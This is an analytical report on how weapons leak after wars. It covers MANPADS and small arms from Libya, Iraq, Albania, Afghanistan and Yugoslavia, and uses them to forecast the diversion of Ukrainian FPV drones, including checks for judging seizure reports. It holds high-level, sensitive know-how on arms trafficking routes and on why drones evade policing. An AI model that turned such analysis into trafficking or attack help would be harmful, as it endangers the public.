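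Slate, drawing on a 1999 history by the political scientist Alan Kuperman, reports that countries including the United Arab Emirates, Somalia, Iraq, Qatar, Zambia and North Korea acquired other Stingers, and that Afghan fighters gave some to rebels in Tajikistan, Chechnya and Algeria. Several of the recipients were governments. A government may want a captured weapon to study or copy, and one can be enough for that. The same will be true of drones with good guidance software.

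Worry about the missiles lasted much longer than the war. In January 2005, nearly 16 years after the Soviet withdrawal, Afghanistan's intelligence service announced that it would buy Stingers, working or not, according to The Himalayan Times' *Kabul to buy US-made Stinger missiles*. An analyst quoted by RFE/RL doubted that even the CIA knew how many still worked, since many batteries would have degraded.

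### Newer missiles in Syria

Libya's missiles were nearly all Strela-2Ms, a Soviet model from around 1970, and newer ones might have done more damage. Syria is a partial test of that possibility. Small Arms Survey's *Fire and Forget* found in 2014 that Syrian armed groups had obtained at least eight models since 2011, including three that researchers had never before seen outside government control. The newer types included the Russian Igla-S and the Chinese FN-6, which have longer range and resist decoys better than the Strela-2.

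Some of the missiles worked, and rebels posted videos of what appear to be successful attacks on government aircraft. Groups rarely film their failures, but rebel commanders described many to The New York Times. One said his fighters had captured as many as 50 old Strelas at a base near Aleppo and that almost none worked. Four of his Igla-1 missiles failed to fire before a fifth hit an aircraft. Another commander complained that most of his FN-6s didn't work either, and that some had exploded and killed or wounded six of his men. The FN-6 was still in production, so age is unlikely to explain its failures.

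Looters did not supply all of these missiles. Russia had refused to sell Syria the shoulder-fired Igla, and the FN-6 does not appear in any record of the Syrian army's imports. In *Acquisition and Use of MANPADS Against Commercial Aviation* (RAND Corporation, 2019), Zeigler, Hou and colleagues describe a route by which Qatar is believed to have bought missiles through Sudan and sent them to the rebels through Turkey. They conclude from past attacks that most armed groups got their MANPADS from foreign sponsors. A forecast based on depots alone would miss missiles supplied this way. The groups that used missiles most effectively often had a government's support, and a government can also supply drones and instructors.

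Syria also produced a false alarm. In November 2012 Russia's foreign minister said there was "confirmed information" that rebels had 50 Stingers. Small Arms Survey searched the videos and photographs and found no evidence of Stingers. The only picture published with such reports showed a different missile.

### Attacks on civil aircraft

RAND has the fullest public list of missile attacks on civilian aircraft. Zeigler and colleagues merged three databases and found 65 attacks by armed groups between 1973 and 2007, which killed more than 1,000 people. They found nine of these in only one database and looked for confirmation online. The list includes misses and three plots that police or others stopped before launch. An older US government count covers only aircraft that missiles hit. It lists 40 up to 2011, with 28 crashes and more than 800 deaths.

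There were 8 attacks in the 1970s, 21 in the 1980s, 29 in the 1990s and 7 in the 2000s. RAND found none from 2008 to 2018, even though looters in Iraq, Libya and Syria had emptied government arsenals of shoulder-fired missiles (MANPADS) by then. *MANPADS* (2026), a position paper from IFALPA, the international federation of airline pilots, estimates that several thousand of the missiles are now in non-state hands and describes the threat as growing. It cites RAND's totals for past attacks and lists no later incident.

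All but six of the 65 attacks took place in countries at war, and 22 took place in Angola alone, where the rebel group UNITA was fighting the government. The attacks in Angola stopped when the civil war ended in 2002, although the country still had over a thousand missiles when RAND compiled its data. Zeigler and colleagues attribute seven attacks to Stingers, but their country-by-country descriptions include only five. All five happened during the wars in Angola and Afghanistan, where the United States had supplied Stingers to the rebels, and none involved a Stinger that had leaked to another country.

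As a base rate, about a third of the armed groups known or suspected to have acquired MANPADS have fired one at an aircraft, and about a sixth have attacked a civilian aircraft. These shares come from RAND, which lists 57 such groups. It scores 18 as having used a missile against an aircraft of any kind. Ten tried to hit a civilian aircraft, and nine of them succeeded. The figure of 18 is probably too low, because RAND records no such attacks by armed groups in Ukraine, while an analyst at IHS Jane's, a defence publisher, counted Ukraine among the places with confirmed attacks in 2014. The figure of 57 may be too high, because some of the suspected groups may never have had a missile. Small Arms Survey counted more than 72 groups in a 2017 overview, but it included past holders.

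These rates per group are a better guide than rates per missile, because ten missiles held by a group that wants to shoot down airliners may be more dangerous than a thousand held by one cautious militia. Abkhazian separatists in Georgia attempted five attacks on airliners within three months in 1993, and UNITA attempted four within four months in 1991.

### Why so few missing missiles did harm

**Age and damage.** Most of Libya's missiles were 25 to 40 years old in 2011, well past their estimated shelf life of 10 to 20 years. When explosives specialists examined 499 Libyan launch tubes in 2012 and 2013, about a quarter were damaged beyond use or were debris from the bombing. But shelf life is only a rough guide. International experts later tested components found outside Libya and reported that they still worked, and in 2002 al-Qaeda fired missiles from the 1970s at an Israeli airliner in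 Mombasa, Kenya.

A lack of batteries may have mattered more than the missiles' age. A British official described an acute shortage of batteries in Libya, partly because fighters had used them up in practice without realising that each lasts about 30 seconds. Gripstocks were scarce too. UN experts examined 32 missiles and tubes, which came with only four gripstocks.

An FPV drone ages faster than a missile, but anyone can buy a replacement lithium battery, controller or pair of goggles. The explosive charge is the only essential part that shops don't sell, so it is the nearest equivalent to a missile's gripstock. The number of leftover drones will fall within a few years because of age, but probably not because of a shortage of parts.

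**Training.** Few of the people who looted Libya's depots had any training. Photographs from 2011 show Libyan fighters on patrol with launch tubes but no launchers, and one man aiming a tube upside down at troops on the ground, a target the missile could not have hit even with a launcher. By contrast, Ukraine and Russia have trained large numbers of drone pilots, and civilians learn to fly similar aircraft as a hobby. Flying an FPV drone into a moving target is difficult, but terminal guidance automates the hardest part. Lack of skill will therefore limit the use of drones much less than it limited the use of missiles, especially near places where veterans settle.

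**Shoulder-fired missiles performed poorly against difficult targets.** In Afghanistan, only about 3 percent of the Strela-2s that rebels fired hit anything. Thousands of looted missiles were loose in Iraq after 2003, but by one count the United States had lost only 75 helicopters there by 2011. Enemy fire brought down about half of them, and shoulder-fired missiles caused only some of those losses. Large jets also often survive attacks. In RAND's data, 7 of 17 attacks on jets ended in a crash, compared with 34 of 41 attacks on propeller aircraft.

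A gang can use even an old drone against an easy target, such as a parked car or an undefended guard post, and if it misses, a replacement costs a few hundred dollars.

**Reluctance to sell or fire.** Libyan militias did not want to part with their missiles, which they saw as military assets and political leverage. Many commanders also feared attacks on the airliners their own families used. Neither motive seems likely to limit the spread of drones. A crate of FPV drones gives a commander little leverage, and its value falls every month, so he has a reason to sell early. He can also sell some without much fear that a buyer will use them on his relatives.

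**Policing.** Governments trained border guards to recognise MANPADS, and the teams in Libya removed thousands of missiles and components. These measures must have had some effect, but nobody has shown how much. Policing can't be the whole explanation, because armed groups inside Libya still held thousands of missiles in 2014, where no effective police force could reach them, and no attack on an airliner followed there either. Policing will also be harder with drones, because a quadcopter without its warhead looks like a hobby drone, while a launch tube is obviously part of a weapon. Searching for the explosives is likely to work better than searching for the aircraft.

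**Lack of demand.** A MANPADS is useful for shooting at aircraft and very little else. Most criminals have no reason to do that, and terrorists have simpler methods. At about the time the two missiles missed the airliner carrying 271 people at Mombasa, a car bomb at a nearby hotel killed or injured more than 50. A small number of armed groups did want MANPADS. In 2003, al-Qaeda in Iraq reportedly paid twice the official buyback price for them.

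Many more people have a use for a small drone than for a missile, because a drone can scout, carry goods over a prison wall or kill a rival. But many of them can already buy a drone legally, which should lower the price of a stolen one and the risk anyone will take to get it. Missiles had no legal substitute. Because these differences have opposite effects on demand, lack of demand is the hardest of the reasons to apply to drones.

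Ageing is the only factor that clearly limits drones as it limited missiles. Training, performance, reluctance and policing all give weaker protection against drones, and demand could be higher or lower than it was for missiles. The calm after the war in Libya is therefore not a good reason to expect few attacks with leaked drones.

### Using the rates with care

If the Libyan shares applied to the previous section's middle estimate of 600,000 Ukrainian FPV drones, 100,000 to 400,000 would be unaccounted for and about 1,100 would be documented abroad within four years. These numbers are useful mainly as a warning to officials not to assume that every missing drone has reached criminals, or that the drones seized abroad are the only ones there.

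The upper figure of 400,000 probably applies only to the worst endings. Libya's government collapsed and looters walked into unguarded depots, and something similar might follow a Russian victory. Under a peace agreement or a stalemate, the Ukrainian state would keep control of its main stores, and the share lost to looting should be far smaller. The share unaccounted for could still be high if records of use are poor.

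Libya also got an exceptional recovery effort, which Andrew Shapiro, the American official in charge, called the most extensive of its kind in US history. Governments made that effort because one missile can kill everyone on an airliner, and the 65 attacks in RAND's data killed an average of about 15 people each. They are unlikely to send teams across a country to recover $400 drones that each threaten a few people. If the recovery teams caused part of the calm after 2011, that calm is a poor guide to what happens without them.

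Attacks will also be harder to count. An airliner crash is investigated and makes the news, but police may record a drone attack that kills one man in a gang feud as an ordinary bombing. A lack of reports would therefore be weaker evidence of safety than it was in North Africa.

The Libyan figure for missiles documented abroad, 0.2 to 1 percent over four years, can serve as a floor for the share of complete drones that will turn up outside Ukraine after a collapse. RAND found that about a third of suspected holders used their missiles. That can serve as a cautious starting estimate of the share of armed groups with military drones that will use them, and the arguments about training and targets are reasons to raise it. The forecast should not use the Libyan rate of attacks per missing missile, because that rate measures how often people shot at airliners, and most people with a stolen drone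 will want it for something else.

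## Learning from looted depots and post-war small arms

Gangs, militias and frightened householders all want rifles and pistols, which makes these weapons a better guide than missiles to the demand for small drones. Albania, Iraq, Libya, Afghanistan and the former Yugoslavia each lost control of a large stock of small arms. The published numbers need checking because several of the best-known are guesses or come from simple models.

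### Albania, 1997

In early 1997 pyramid schemes collapsed in Albania, and rioters broke into army depots around the country. The police count 549,775 stolen weapons, while early UN reports gave 643,220. Khakee and Florquin, who studied guns in neighbouring Kosovo for the Small Arms Survey, point out that nobody has explained the gap of almost 100,000. Global Initiative's *Unburying guns from Albania's past* reports that looters also took 839 million rounds of ammunition and 16 million explosive items.

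The size of the army's stock before the riots is unclear, but later figures allow an estimate. Small Arms Survey's *Trickle and Torrent* (2006) lists 148,742 military firearms in Albania in 2005, and Gobinet's *Significant Surpluses* reports that the defence ministry declared 258,992 surplus weapons in 2011. Adding either number to the losses gives an original stock of about 800,000, of which the state lost 68 to 81 percent. The true share may be higher, because some of the later holdings were probably looted guns that people had handed back.

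Many of the weapons went to Kosovo, where the Kosovo Liberation Army (KLA) was fighting Serbian rule. Nine of 15 former KLA fighters told Khakee and Florquin's team that Albania was their most important channel after 1997, and one described carrying rifles over the mountains with horses and donkeys. The usual estimate, that 150,000 looted weapons reached Kosovo and Macedonia, is "just an educated guess" according to Khakee and Florquin, but Gobinet cites them for it without that caveat. The KLA probably had only 32,000 to 40,000 weapons in 1999, so most of the 150,000 would have had to go to civilians or to Macedonia. If half of the KLA's weapons came from the looted depots, it received at least 16,000 or so of them.

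This trade was fast. *You Have Removed the Devil From Our Door* (Faltas and Paes, 2003), an assessment of a UN weapons collection project, describes an export boom around the 1999 Kosovo war. Afterwards, villagers without links to organised crime found it harder to sell their weapons. Many then handed weapons in, but mostly those least useful to a fighter. By September 2001 the authorities had recovered 19 percent of the bolt-action rifles, 8 percent of the AK-47s and 0.4 percent of the pistols.

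By 2005 they had collected about 223,000 guns according to Global Initiative, or 201,365 according to *Weapons Collection Initiatives in South Eastern Europe* (Hvidemose, Istrefi and colleagues, 2009). That is around 40 percent of the number looted, although some of them may have been in private hands before the riots. In April 2021, 24 years after the looting, police found 18 sites in Tirana where a group stored and modified military weapons for sale. Most of the weapons dated from 1997.

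### Iraq, 2003

Small Arms Survey's *From Chaos to Coherence* (2004) estimates that the Iraqi armed forces lost at least 4.2 million firearms after the US-led invasion. The estimate comes from multiplying troop numbers from 1989, about a million soldiers and 850,000 paramilitary reservists, by 2.25 firearms each. Other works often repeat the figure as if it were a count.

The estimate depends heavily on the number of firearms assumed per soldier and reservist. Finland, which also relies on a large reserve, had 1.15, and at that rate Iraq would have lost 2.1 million firearms. The average for the 25 military inventories in *Trickle and Torrent* is 3.2, which would put the loss at 5.9 million. The share lost is more certain than the number, because so few firearms remained in state hands that the new police force had to import pistols.

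Gun prices in Iraq fell after the 2003 invasion and recovered within weeks. An AK-47 cost $150 to $300 before the invasion, $25 to $150 in April and May, and $200 to $300 by the autumn. By early summer, smugglers were reportedly bringing guns into Iraq from Iran and Syria. Iraqis evidently wanted most of the looted guns themselves, although the quick recovery could also mean that fewer guns had been looted than people thought.

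Looted munitions had a longer effect. FAS's *Iraq’s Looted Arms Depots* cites a US Government Accountability Office (GAO) finding that insurgents used them extensively in roadside bombs. The GAO also reported that many storage sites were still unsecured three and a half years after the invasion, according to the Center for Public Integrity. Saddam Hussein had spread ammunition over more than 10,000 supply points, including schools and mosques. Middle East Eye's *'Irresponsible arms transfers' key factor in IS arsenal* describes an Amnesty International report that Islamic State later looted many of them.

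### Libya and the war in Mali

Gaddafi's government had 400,000 to 1,000,000 firearms, mostly Kalashnikovs, in depots across Libya, according to *Brothers Came Back with Weapons* (Marsh, 2017), a study published by the US National Defense University. Marsh found no research behind the often-quoted figure of 20 million. Rebels took over many of the depots in 2011, and commentators, including Marsh, feared the weapons would reach terrorists around the world.

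Most of the weapons stayed in the region. The outflow peaked in 2012 and 2013 and then declined. Marsh found large flows to Mali, Gaza, Syria and Egypt's Sinai peninsula, and smaller ones to Libya's other neighbours. He detected no significant flow across the Mediterranean, although smugglers were taking large numbers of people along that route.

He gives two reasons for the decline. Governments intercepted convoys, especially after France sent troops to Mali in January 2013. Fighting also resumed inside Libya in 2014, which made weapons more valuable there. By 2016 a Kalashnikov sold for $1,300 in Libya, and traffickers were shipping guns into the country. Greek authorities seized 5,000 firearms bound for Libya in December 2015, and Spanish authorities seized 11,400 in October 2016. Both explanations fit the timing, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

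Few guns are documented as having left Libya. Algeria reported seizing 183 Libyan firearms in the year to March 2012, Niger reported 180 weapons in 2012, and researchers identified 57 rifles of a typically Libyan model in Gaza. These total 420, about 0.1 percent of the low estimate of Libya's stock. Egypt seized hundreds more but gave no exact count. If the authorities and researchers found only one in a hundred of the guns that left, about 42,000 left the country, or 4 to 10 percent of Libya's estimated stock.

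Even so, Libyan weapons helped start a war in Mali. Hundreds of fighters from the Tuareg, a Saharan people, drove home from Libya with mortars, anti-tank weapons and heavy machine guns, which had all been scarce in northern Mali. They joined local separatists and rebelled in January 2012. Within three months the government had lost control of large areas of the north. The rebels' firepower, particularly the heavy machine guns mounted on off-road vehicles, surprised Malian officers.

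After that, Libya was no longer the main supplier. French troops later seized tons of material from the rebels, most of which had belonged to the Malian army. Each depot the rebels captured made it easier to take the next one. Armed groups in Gaza and Syria already had other suppliers, so Libyan weapons added to their arsenals but gave them little that was new. The number of weapons that leak is therefore a poor measure of the harm. A small shipment can start a war if it gives a group something it lacked and the army it faces is weak.

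### Afghanistan, 2021

The Taliban captured almost all of the Afghan army's weapons when they took Kabul in August 2021. The US Defense Department had bought 427,015 small arms and light weapons for Afghanistan since 2005 and estimated that 316,260 were still in the country. The Taliban said they had taken more than 300,000 light arms. The close match makes this the best-documented stock of the five, although the American figure excludes weapons that other governments paid for.

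In *Open Markets*, Blancafort, LeBrun and Varisco (2025) report on nearly two years of price checks at informal arms markets in Afghanistan and Pakistan. They found no sign of mass losses and describe cross-border smuggling as a "slow drip". Taliban leaders want tight control of the weapons, partly to keep them from rivals. In November 2024 their supreme leader banned anyone else from authorising the distribution of arms. But local commanders still trade weapons unofficially, and the researchers think that supplies to the Pakistani Taliban and al-Qaeda are probably significant.

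Prices also suggest a tight market. In two eastern provinces, the average price of an American M4 rifle rose from $1,787 in late 2022 to $3,813 in mid-2024, and that of the older M16 rose from $1,020 to $2,434. *Open Markets* reports these increases as 13 and 38 percent, but its own averages give 113 and 139 percent. Night-vision devices became 70 percent cheaper over the same period. A large influx of rifles would normally lower prices, though strong demand from militants could have raised them anyway.

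Arab News' *Half a million weapons lost or smuggled after Taliban takeover in Afghanistan* (2025) summarises a BBC report with a much higher estimate. The BBC's sources said that half a million weapons had been lost, sold or smuggled, which is more than all the small arms in the American count. The starting figure of about a million captured items seems to include other military equipment, so the estimate may mix rifles with radios and night-vision sights. At the other extreme, Dawn's *Equipment, weapons left behind by US in Afghanistan*, citing the Washington Post, reports that Pakistan has seized at least 63 weapons whose serial numbers match American deliveries, or 0.02 percent of the stock.

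### Yugoslav guns and European criminals

Yugoslavia's armed forces had about 3.1 million firearms in 1989, two years before the country began to break up. Inventories from between 2001 and 2011 for Serbia, Bosnia, Croatia, Macedonia and Montenegro total 1.6 million, or 1.9 million with a higher estimate for Bosnia. The remaining 38 to 48 percent is an upper limit on what leaked from the original stock, because it includes weapons that were destroyed and those Slovenia kept. Imports during the wars complicate the sum, since some of the guns in the later inventories may be new.

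Many of the missing guns went to private homes. Khakee and Florquin estimate that civilians in Kosovo alone had 330,000 to 460,000 guns in 2003, though some of these came from Albania. Owners buried them in gardens or built hiding places into their houses.

From there the guns have moved in small numbers. Smugglers took only tens or occasionally hundreds across Kosovo's borders because people, cigarettes and fuel were more profitable. Albania's looted Kalashnikovs entered the same trade, and Global Initiative lists the Italian mafia and groups in Greece, Montenegro and Kosovo among the buyers. Nobody has a reliable total for the Balkan weapons that reached criminals in the rest of Europe. The trade has mattered because it has lasted so long, as the earlier evidence on guns from the 1990s also showed.

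### Comparing the cases

The table separates the share of its stock that each state lost from the share that later left the country. News reports often confuse the two. The 80 to 100 percent figure for Iraq and Libya is a judgement, because neither country has the records needed to calculate it.

| Case | Stock | Lost by the state | Left the country | Reliability of the stock figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
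| Albania, 1997 | about 800,000 | 68–81% | 2–19% | Fair: losses counted, the rest inferred from later inventories |
| Iraq, 2003 | 2.1–5.9 million | 80–100% | No usable figure | Poor: modelled from troop numbers |
| Libya, 2011 | 400,000–1 million | 80–100% | 0.04–10% | Poor: one expert's range |
| Afghanistan, 2021 | 316,000 | nearly 100% | 0.02–50% | Good for weapons the US paid for |
| Yugoslavia, from 1991 | 3.1 million | at most 38–48% | No usable figure | Good for 1989, weaker for later years |

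The high figure for Afghanistan, half a million items out of a million, comes from the BBC. It includes items lost inside the country, so the share that went abroad is probably far lower. The table leaves out Syria, where the Assad government fell in December 2024, because there is no comparable public count of what its depots held or lost.

### How the weapons got out

**State collapse** moved the most weapons the fastest. *Trickle and Torrent* also lists South Vietnam, whose fall in 1975 gave North Vietnam more than 2.1 million American-supplied small arms, and Somalia, where looters took several hundred thousand in 1991.

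**Transfer by a sponsor** is more common than looting. Small Arms Survey's *The Legal-Illicit Link* (2002) found that government patronage was the leading source of arms for most non-state groups. When a government collapses, whoever captures its weapons can also become a new sponsor. Weapons from South Vietnam's stock turned up around the world for more than a decade, and the Taliban now appear to supply their allies.

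**Battlefield loss** of weapons can sustain a war once it has started, as in Mali. Marsh also found clear evidence that Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, captured very large stocks of arms from the police and army, while reports that it received Libyan weapons remained unconfirmed.

**Corrupt sale** moves fewer weapons at a time but can continue for as long as a war does. Former KLA fighters estimated that they bought 5 to 25 percent of their weapons from sources in Serbia and captured only 1.5 to 2 percent from Serbian forces. These estimates are recollections from a small group, but they suggest that buying from corrupt suppliers on the enemy's side can yield more weapons than capture. Corruption also continues in peacetime. The journalist Alice Elizabeth Taylor describes a theft of automatic weapons and grenades from an Albanian base near Vlora that many believed was an inside job.

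**Slow sale by households** probably moves the fewest guns in any one year, but it lasts the longest. It can also start before a war ends, as it did during the 2011 war in Libya, when Libyan refugees in Tunisia sold Kalashnikovs along with their other belongings.

### Why the survival of the state matters more than the size of the stock

Russia's defence ministry reported losing 66,679 rifled weapons in 2004. Nine years of losses at that rate would exceed the Albanian police's total for 1997. But Ukraine's armed forces had about 7 million firearms at the time, and Russia's presumably had more, so Russia lost less than 1 percent of its stock that year. Albania had a far smaller stock and lost most of it within weeks.

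Afghanistan before 2021 is a useful test because its government was corrupt, at war and poor at keeping records. When the government fell, 26 percent of the weapons the United States had supplied since 2005 were no longer in the country. If deliveries were spread evenly over those 16 years, the loss was about 3 percent a year, including weapons that wore out or were destroyed. The records may have missed some theft, but the loss was still far smaller than when a government collapses.

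A forecaster can therefore start with losses of 1 to 3 percent a year if the state survives and 70 to 100 percent if it collapses. For the middle estimate of 600,000 Ukrainian FPV drones, that means losing 6,000 to 18,000 in the first year if the state survives, or 420,000 to 600,000 if it collapses. The lower range is probably too low, because armies keep much better records of rifles than of FPV drones. The loss rate for drones could plausibly be several times the rate for rifles.

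The range for a collapse is also higher than the estimate of 400,000 drones based on the Libyan missiles. The missile figure counts only missiles still missing two years later, while the small-arms figure counts every weapon that left state control. Neither figure measures how many weapons reached criminals or crossed a border.

How widely weapons spread after a collapse depends on who takes the depots. In Albania and Libya, crowds and rival militias took most of the weapons, so traffickers could buy from thousands of separate owners. In Afghanistan, a single organisation, the Taliban, took nearly everything and had reasons to keep it. A Russian victory in Ukraine could lead to either outcome. Weapons in depots that the Russian army captured intact would spread mainly if Moscow chose to pass them on, while anyone could take the drones that fleeing units abandoned.

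### Whether drones could keep flowing for decades

Guns from old wars are still in use because rifles last so long. Small Arms Survey (2012) collected data on 80,000 illicit weapons in Afghanistan, Iraq and Somalia. Most of the small arms were Kalashnikov types, and most of the light weapons were Soviet or Chinese designs first fielded decades earlier.

Complete drones do not stay useful for nearly as long as rifles. With the three-year half-life estimated earlier for use against undefended targets, only about 400 of every 100,000 leaked FPV drones would still be useful after 24 years, the time between Albania's riots and the police raids in Tirana. If rifles have a half-life of 30 years, about 57,000 of every 100,000 would still be useful. Even if the drones' half-life were six years, only about 6,000 would be useful by then.

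The short life of leaked drones would do little to prevent an early surge. Albania's export boom came about two years after the looting, and Libya's outflow peaked one to two years after the depots fell. About 63 percent of leaked drones would still be useful after two years. Their short life might even make the surge larger, because holders would have to sell before the batteries fail.

Drones' short working life would do more to limit their spread if demand came late. If the Kosovo war had begun six years after the looting, Albania's rifles would have been almost as useful as before, but three-quarters of a stock of drones would have stopped working. Wars that begin near Ukraine in the first two or three years after a ceasefire are therefore the most likely to attract its surplus drones.

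Warheads are an exception, because their explosives can outlast the aircraft. Investigators in Albania believe that criminals used explosives from the 1997 looting in later killings, though gangs now tend to prefer explosives from Montenegro, which they consider more effective. Loose munitions also endanger the people who take them. GICHD, a demining centre in Geneva, lists 20 accidental explosions at Albanian munitions sites in 1997, which killed at least 139 people. Drones stored with their warheads attached could cause similar accidents long after they can no longer fly.

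The supply of working drones could also outlast the original stock if people kept building them. Gunsmiths in north-western Pakistan have long made copies of military weapons by hand. In 2019, half of the illicit weapons that Conflict Armament Research documented in Afghanistan were locally made, according to Blancafort and colleagues. FPV drones are easier to build than rifles, and guarding the depots would not stop workshops from making them.

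## Checking reports that weapons are leaking from Ukraine

Judging by past wars, a state that survives loses about 1 to 3 percent of its weapons a year. Reports of leaks from Ukraine could justify changing that estimate, but many only repeat other reports, and some come from governments that want a particular answer. The best evidence is Ukrainian police records, which show that grenades, rockets and rifles have spread widely inside the country. Police abroad have found very few of these weapons. Nobody has published any count for drones, and most of the 2026 news about them goes back to one Italian prosecutor.

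### What Ukrainian police have seized

*Weapons Compass* (Schroeder, Fedirko and colleagues, 2025) examines 2,587 seizures that Ukrainian authorities reported in 2023 and 2024, all with photographs. The Small Arms Survey and CENSS, a research centre in Kyiv, published the study in December 2025. The researchers compared these seizures with 2,895 from 2014 to August 2020, when nearly all the weapons were Soviet or East European models. A NATO grenade in a later photograph therefore very probably arrived after the 2022 invasion.

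The researchers identified the model of 4,129 hand grenades. Of these, 437, or 11 percent, were Western types that had not turned up on Ukraine's illicit market before 2022. The Western share was higher for shoulder-fired rockets, at 50 of 232, or 22 percent. The photographs show only about two dozen portable guided missiles, and just one was Western, a British NLAW anti-tank missile. No Western MANPADS appear in the photographs from those two years.

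Loose weapons are still a serious problem inside Ukraine. The authorities seized 10,311 grenades in 2022–24, up from 4,043 in 2019–21. Grenades turned up in regions far from the front, and in 2024 a hospital patient in the Dnipropetrovsk region found one in a drawer.

Investigators recorded where the weapons came from in only a minority of cases. They did so in 37 cases of people caught selling grenades or rockets, and in 26 of those somebody had found the weapons near the front or in areas that Russian troops had left. The share was nearly the same in court files on Kalashnikov rifles, at almost 70 percent of 155 cases. Both figures may be somewhat too high, because a soldier who stole a weapon from his unit has good reason to say he found it in a trench.

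### Why the 20 percent claim is unlikely

In October 2023 Russia's deputy ambassador to the UN estimated that 20 percent of the arms exported to Ukraine were being diverted. This estimate can't be compared with the 11 percent figure for grenades, because it is the share of Western supplies that is diverted, while 11 percent is the Western share of the grenades that police seize.

Schroeder and colleagues argue that diversion on that scale would have put tens of thousands of Western weapons on the black market, where they would have replaced many of the Soviet ones. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on how many Soviet grenades were already in circulation. Suppose donors had sent 100,000 hand grenades and 20,000 had been diverted. The 437 in the photographs would be about 2 percent of those. If police caught old models at the same rate, the 3,692 old grenades they seized would imply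 about 170,000 in circulation, which isn't absurd after years of war.

The size of the seizures is better evidence. If officials were stealing a fifth of all deliveries, they would have whole crates to sell, and police would sometimes seize one. Police found ten or more grenades of one model 46 times, but only two of those seizures involved Western grenades. Seizures of Western grenades averaged two grenades each, compared with 3.5 for old models. Based on these averages, roughly 1 in 100 seizures of Western grenades was a large batch, compared with about 4 in 100 for old models. This suggests that soldiers are losing or pocketing a few grenades at a time. A lost grenade that a civilian picks up is still diverted, but it isn't a sign of organised theft from depots.

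### What the seizures cannot show

Police find an unknown share of the loose weapons. Ukraine's interior ministry told the researchers that mines keep officers out of former battlefields, and that many police are busy with combat, demining and evacuations. A rise in seizures could mean more loose weapons or more searching. The photographs come from Ukrainian authorities, who have an interest in the result because Ukraine needs donors to keep sending weapons, and who blurred most of the markings, so outsiders can't compare serial numbers with deliveries.

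According to a court file, Ukrainian authorities stopped a vehicle with military plates at a checkpoint in the Donetsk region in October 2024 and found 27 British Starstreak anti-aircraft missiles and 18 American Javelins. The driver reportedly had no papers for them. The other four court cases with Western missiles involved one missile each. As of February 2025, public documents had not settled whether this was a theft or an ordinary delivery with missing paperwork. If it was a theft, the reassuring figures on missiles would need revising.

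The study counts small arms and light weapons but not drones, which is its biggest gap for a forecast about drones. Its photographs also end in 2024, before much of the growth in drone output.

### Weapons from the Russian side

Russian forces are a major source of illicit weapons in Ukraine, although stories about leaks usually concern Ukraine's own stocks. The AK-12, a modern Russian rifle, is a useful marker of weapons from Russian forces because Ukraine's army did not have it before the invasion. Court files from 2023 and 2024 mention AK-12s in 14 of the 23 regions with data, including some in the far west, although AK-12s made up only 9 percent of the 314 rifles that Schroeder and colleagues compared. Police have also seized the RPG-30, a recent Russian anti-tank rocket, in at least seven regions, in one case from arms traffickers in Mykolaiv.

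Russian troops abandoned many of these weapons, but they left others on purpose. Ukrainian investigators dug up 18 rockets that retreating forces had buried in a forest in the Kharkiv region, and found grenades and launchers under the floor of an empty building near Kyiv. In 2024 Ukraine's security service broke up a plot to kill President Zelenskyy. Ukrainian investigators say Russia's Federal Security Service had supplied Ukrainian accomplices with weapons, including a drone carrying a mortar round. This is the study's clearest case of someone passing on an armed drone.

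Russia has also passed on captured missiles. In 2014 Ukrainian forces took a Polish Grom MANPADS from a Russian-backed group in Donetsk. Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that traces weapons, linked the missile to a batch exported to Georgia in 2007, some of which Russian forces captured in the 2008 war there. A Western missile that turns up abroad after the war in Ukraine could likewise have come through Russia.

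There is much less evidence of Russian soldiers selling weapons for their own profit. They would most likely sell them inside Russia, which Ukrainian police records don't cover. A lack of Russian cases in those records is therefore not evidence that Russian units guard their drones better than Ukrainian units do.

### Five checks on a report

An analyst can test a new report with five checks, starting with those that are hardest to fake.

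1. Match the serial or lot number to a delivery. Only this can show who held the weapon before it leaked, as it did with the Grom. European police often can't do it, because governments never compiled a list of the serial numbers they sent to Ukraine. A drone that volunteers assembled may have no number at all except those on its parts.
2. Find out whether the model is new to that market. In May 2023 a Mexican outlet published a photograph of a "Javelin" from Ukraine, but the weapon was an AT-4, which criminals in Latin America had owned for years. A new model can mislead too. Iranian rifle cartridges that police seized in the Zhytomyr region looked like Russian supplies, but the United States had also given Ukraine Iranian ammunition captured at sea. For drones, a commercial quadcopter tells an analyst almost nothing, while a type that only one army uses tells a good deal.
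3. Count how many of the same model were in the seizure. One or two could be battlefield finds. Repeated seizures of dozens suggest that somebody is emptying a store.
4. Look at the packaging. Sealed crates with the same lot number point to a depot or a factory, while loose and dirty weapons point to the battlefield. Boxed drones from one production run would be a warning sign of the same kind.
5. Ask who gains from the story. Russia wants donors to stop sending weapons, and Ukraine wants them to continue. Police forces may want bigger budgets, and people who advertise missiles on the dark web may have none to sell. This check comes last because a motive doesn't make a claim false. It only tells the analyst how much proof to demand.

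### The 2026 stories about mafias and drones

On 28 July 2026 Maurizio de Lucia, the chief prosecutor of Palermo, told the Italian parliament's Antimafia Commission that Cosa Nostra, the Sicilian mafia, was interested in more advanced weapons, such as those on the black market that the war had created. The weapons police had recently found came from the former Yugoslavia, according to Рыбин (2026), in *Итальянская мафия пытается купить дроны, используемые на Украине*, which relays the Italian news agency ANSA. De Lucia also said he had information about purchases of *droni lanciamine*, roughly "mine-launching drones". It isn't clear exactly what he meant, but Попов (2026), in *ANSA*, translates the phrase as munitions launched from drones.

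The case behind the warning is fairly small. *Armi, l'Ucraina è un colabrodo* (Caridi and Pipitone, 2026), published in the Italian newspaper Il Fatto Quotidiano, reports that a prisoner who used a mobile phone to order Kalashnikovs for a Palermo gang also tried to buy a drone of this kind. Investigators stepped in while he was still negotiating and are trying to find out who wanted it and why. The Russian state outlet ИноСМИ published a translation of the article, *Украина стала решетом* (2026).

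This report fails the first four checks because there was no drone to examine. No one has said publicly that the seller was Ukrainian or had a drone from the war. De Lucia also had a possible motive for telling the story. Sky TG24's *De Lucia alla Commissione Antimafia* (2026) describes his public dispute with the justice minister over how much control the mafia has in prisons, and an arms deal run from a cell supports his side. He asked the commission to keep part of his testimony secret, so he may have better evidence. The public part is good evidence that one mafia group wanted an armed drone, but it provides no evidence that the group got one.

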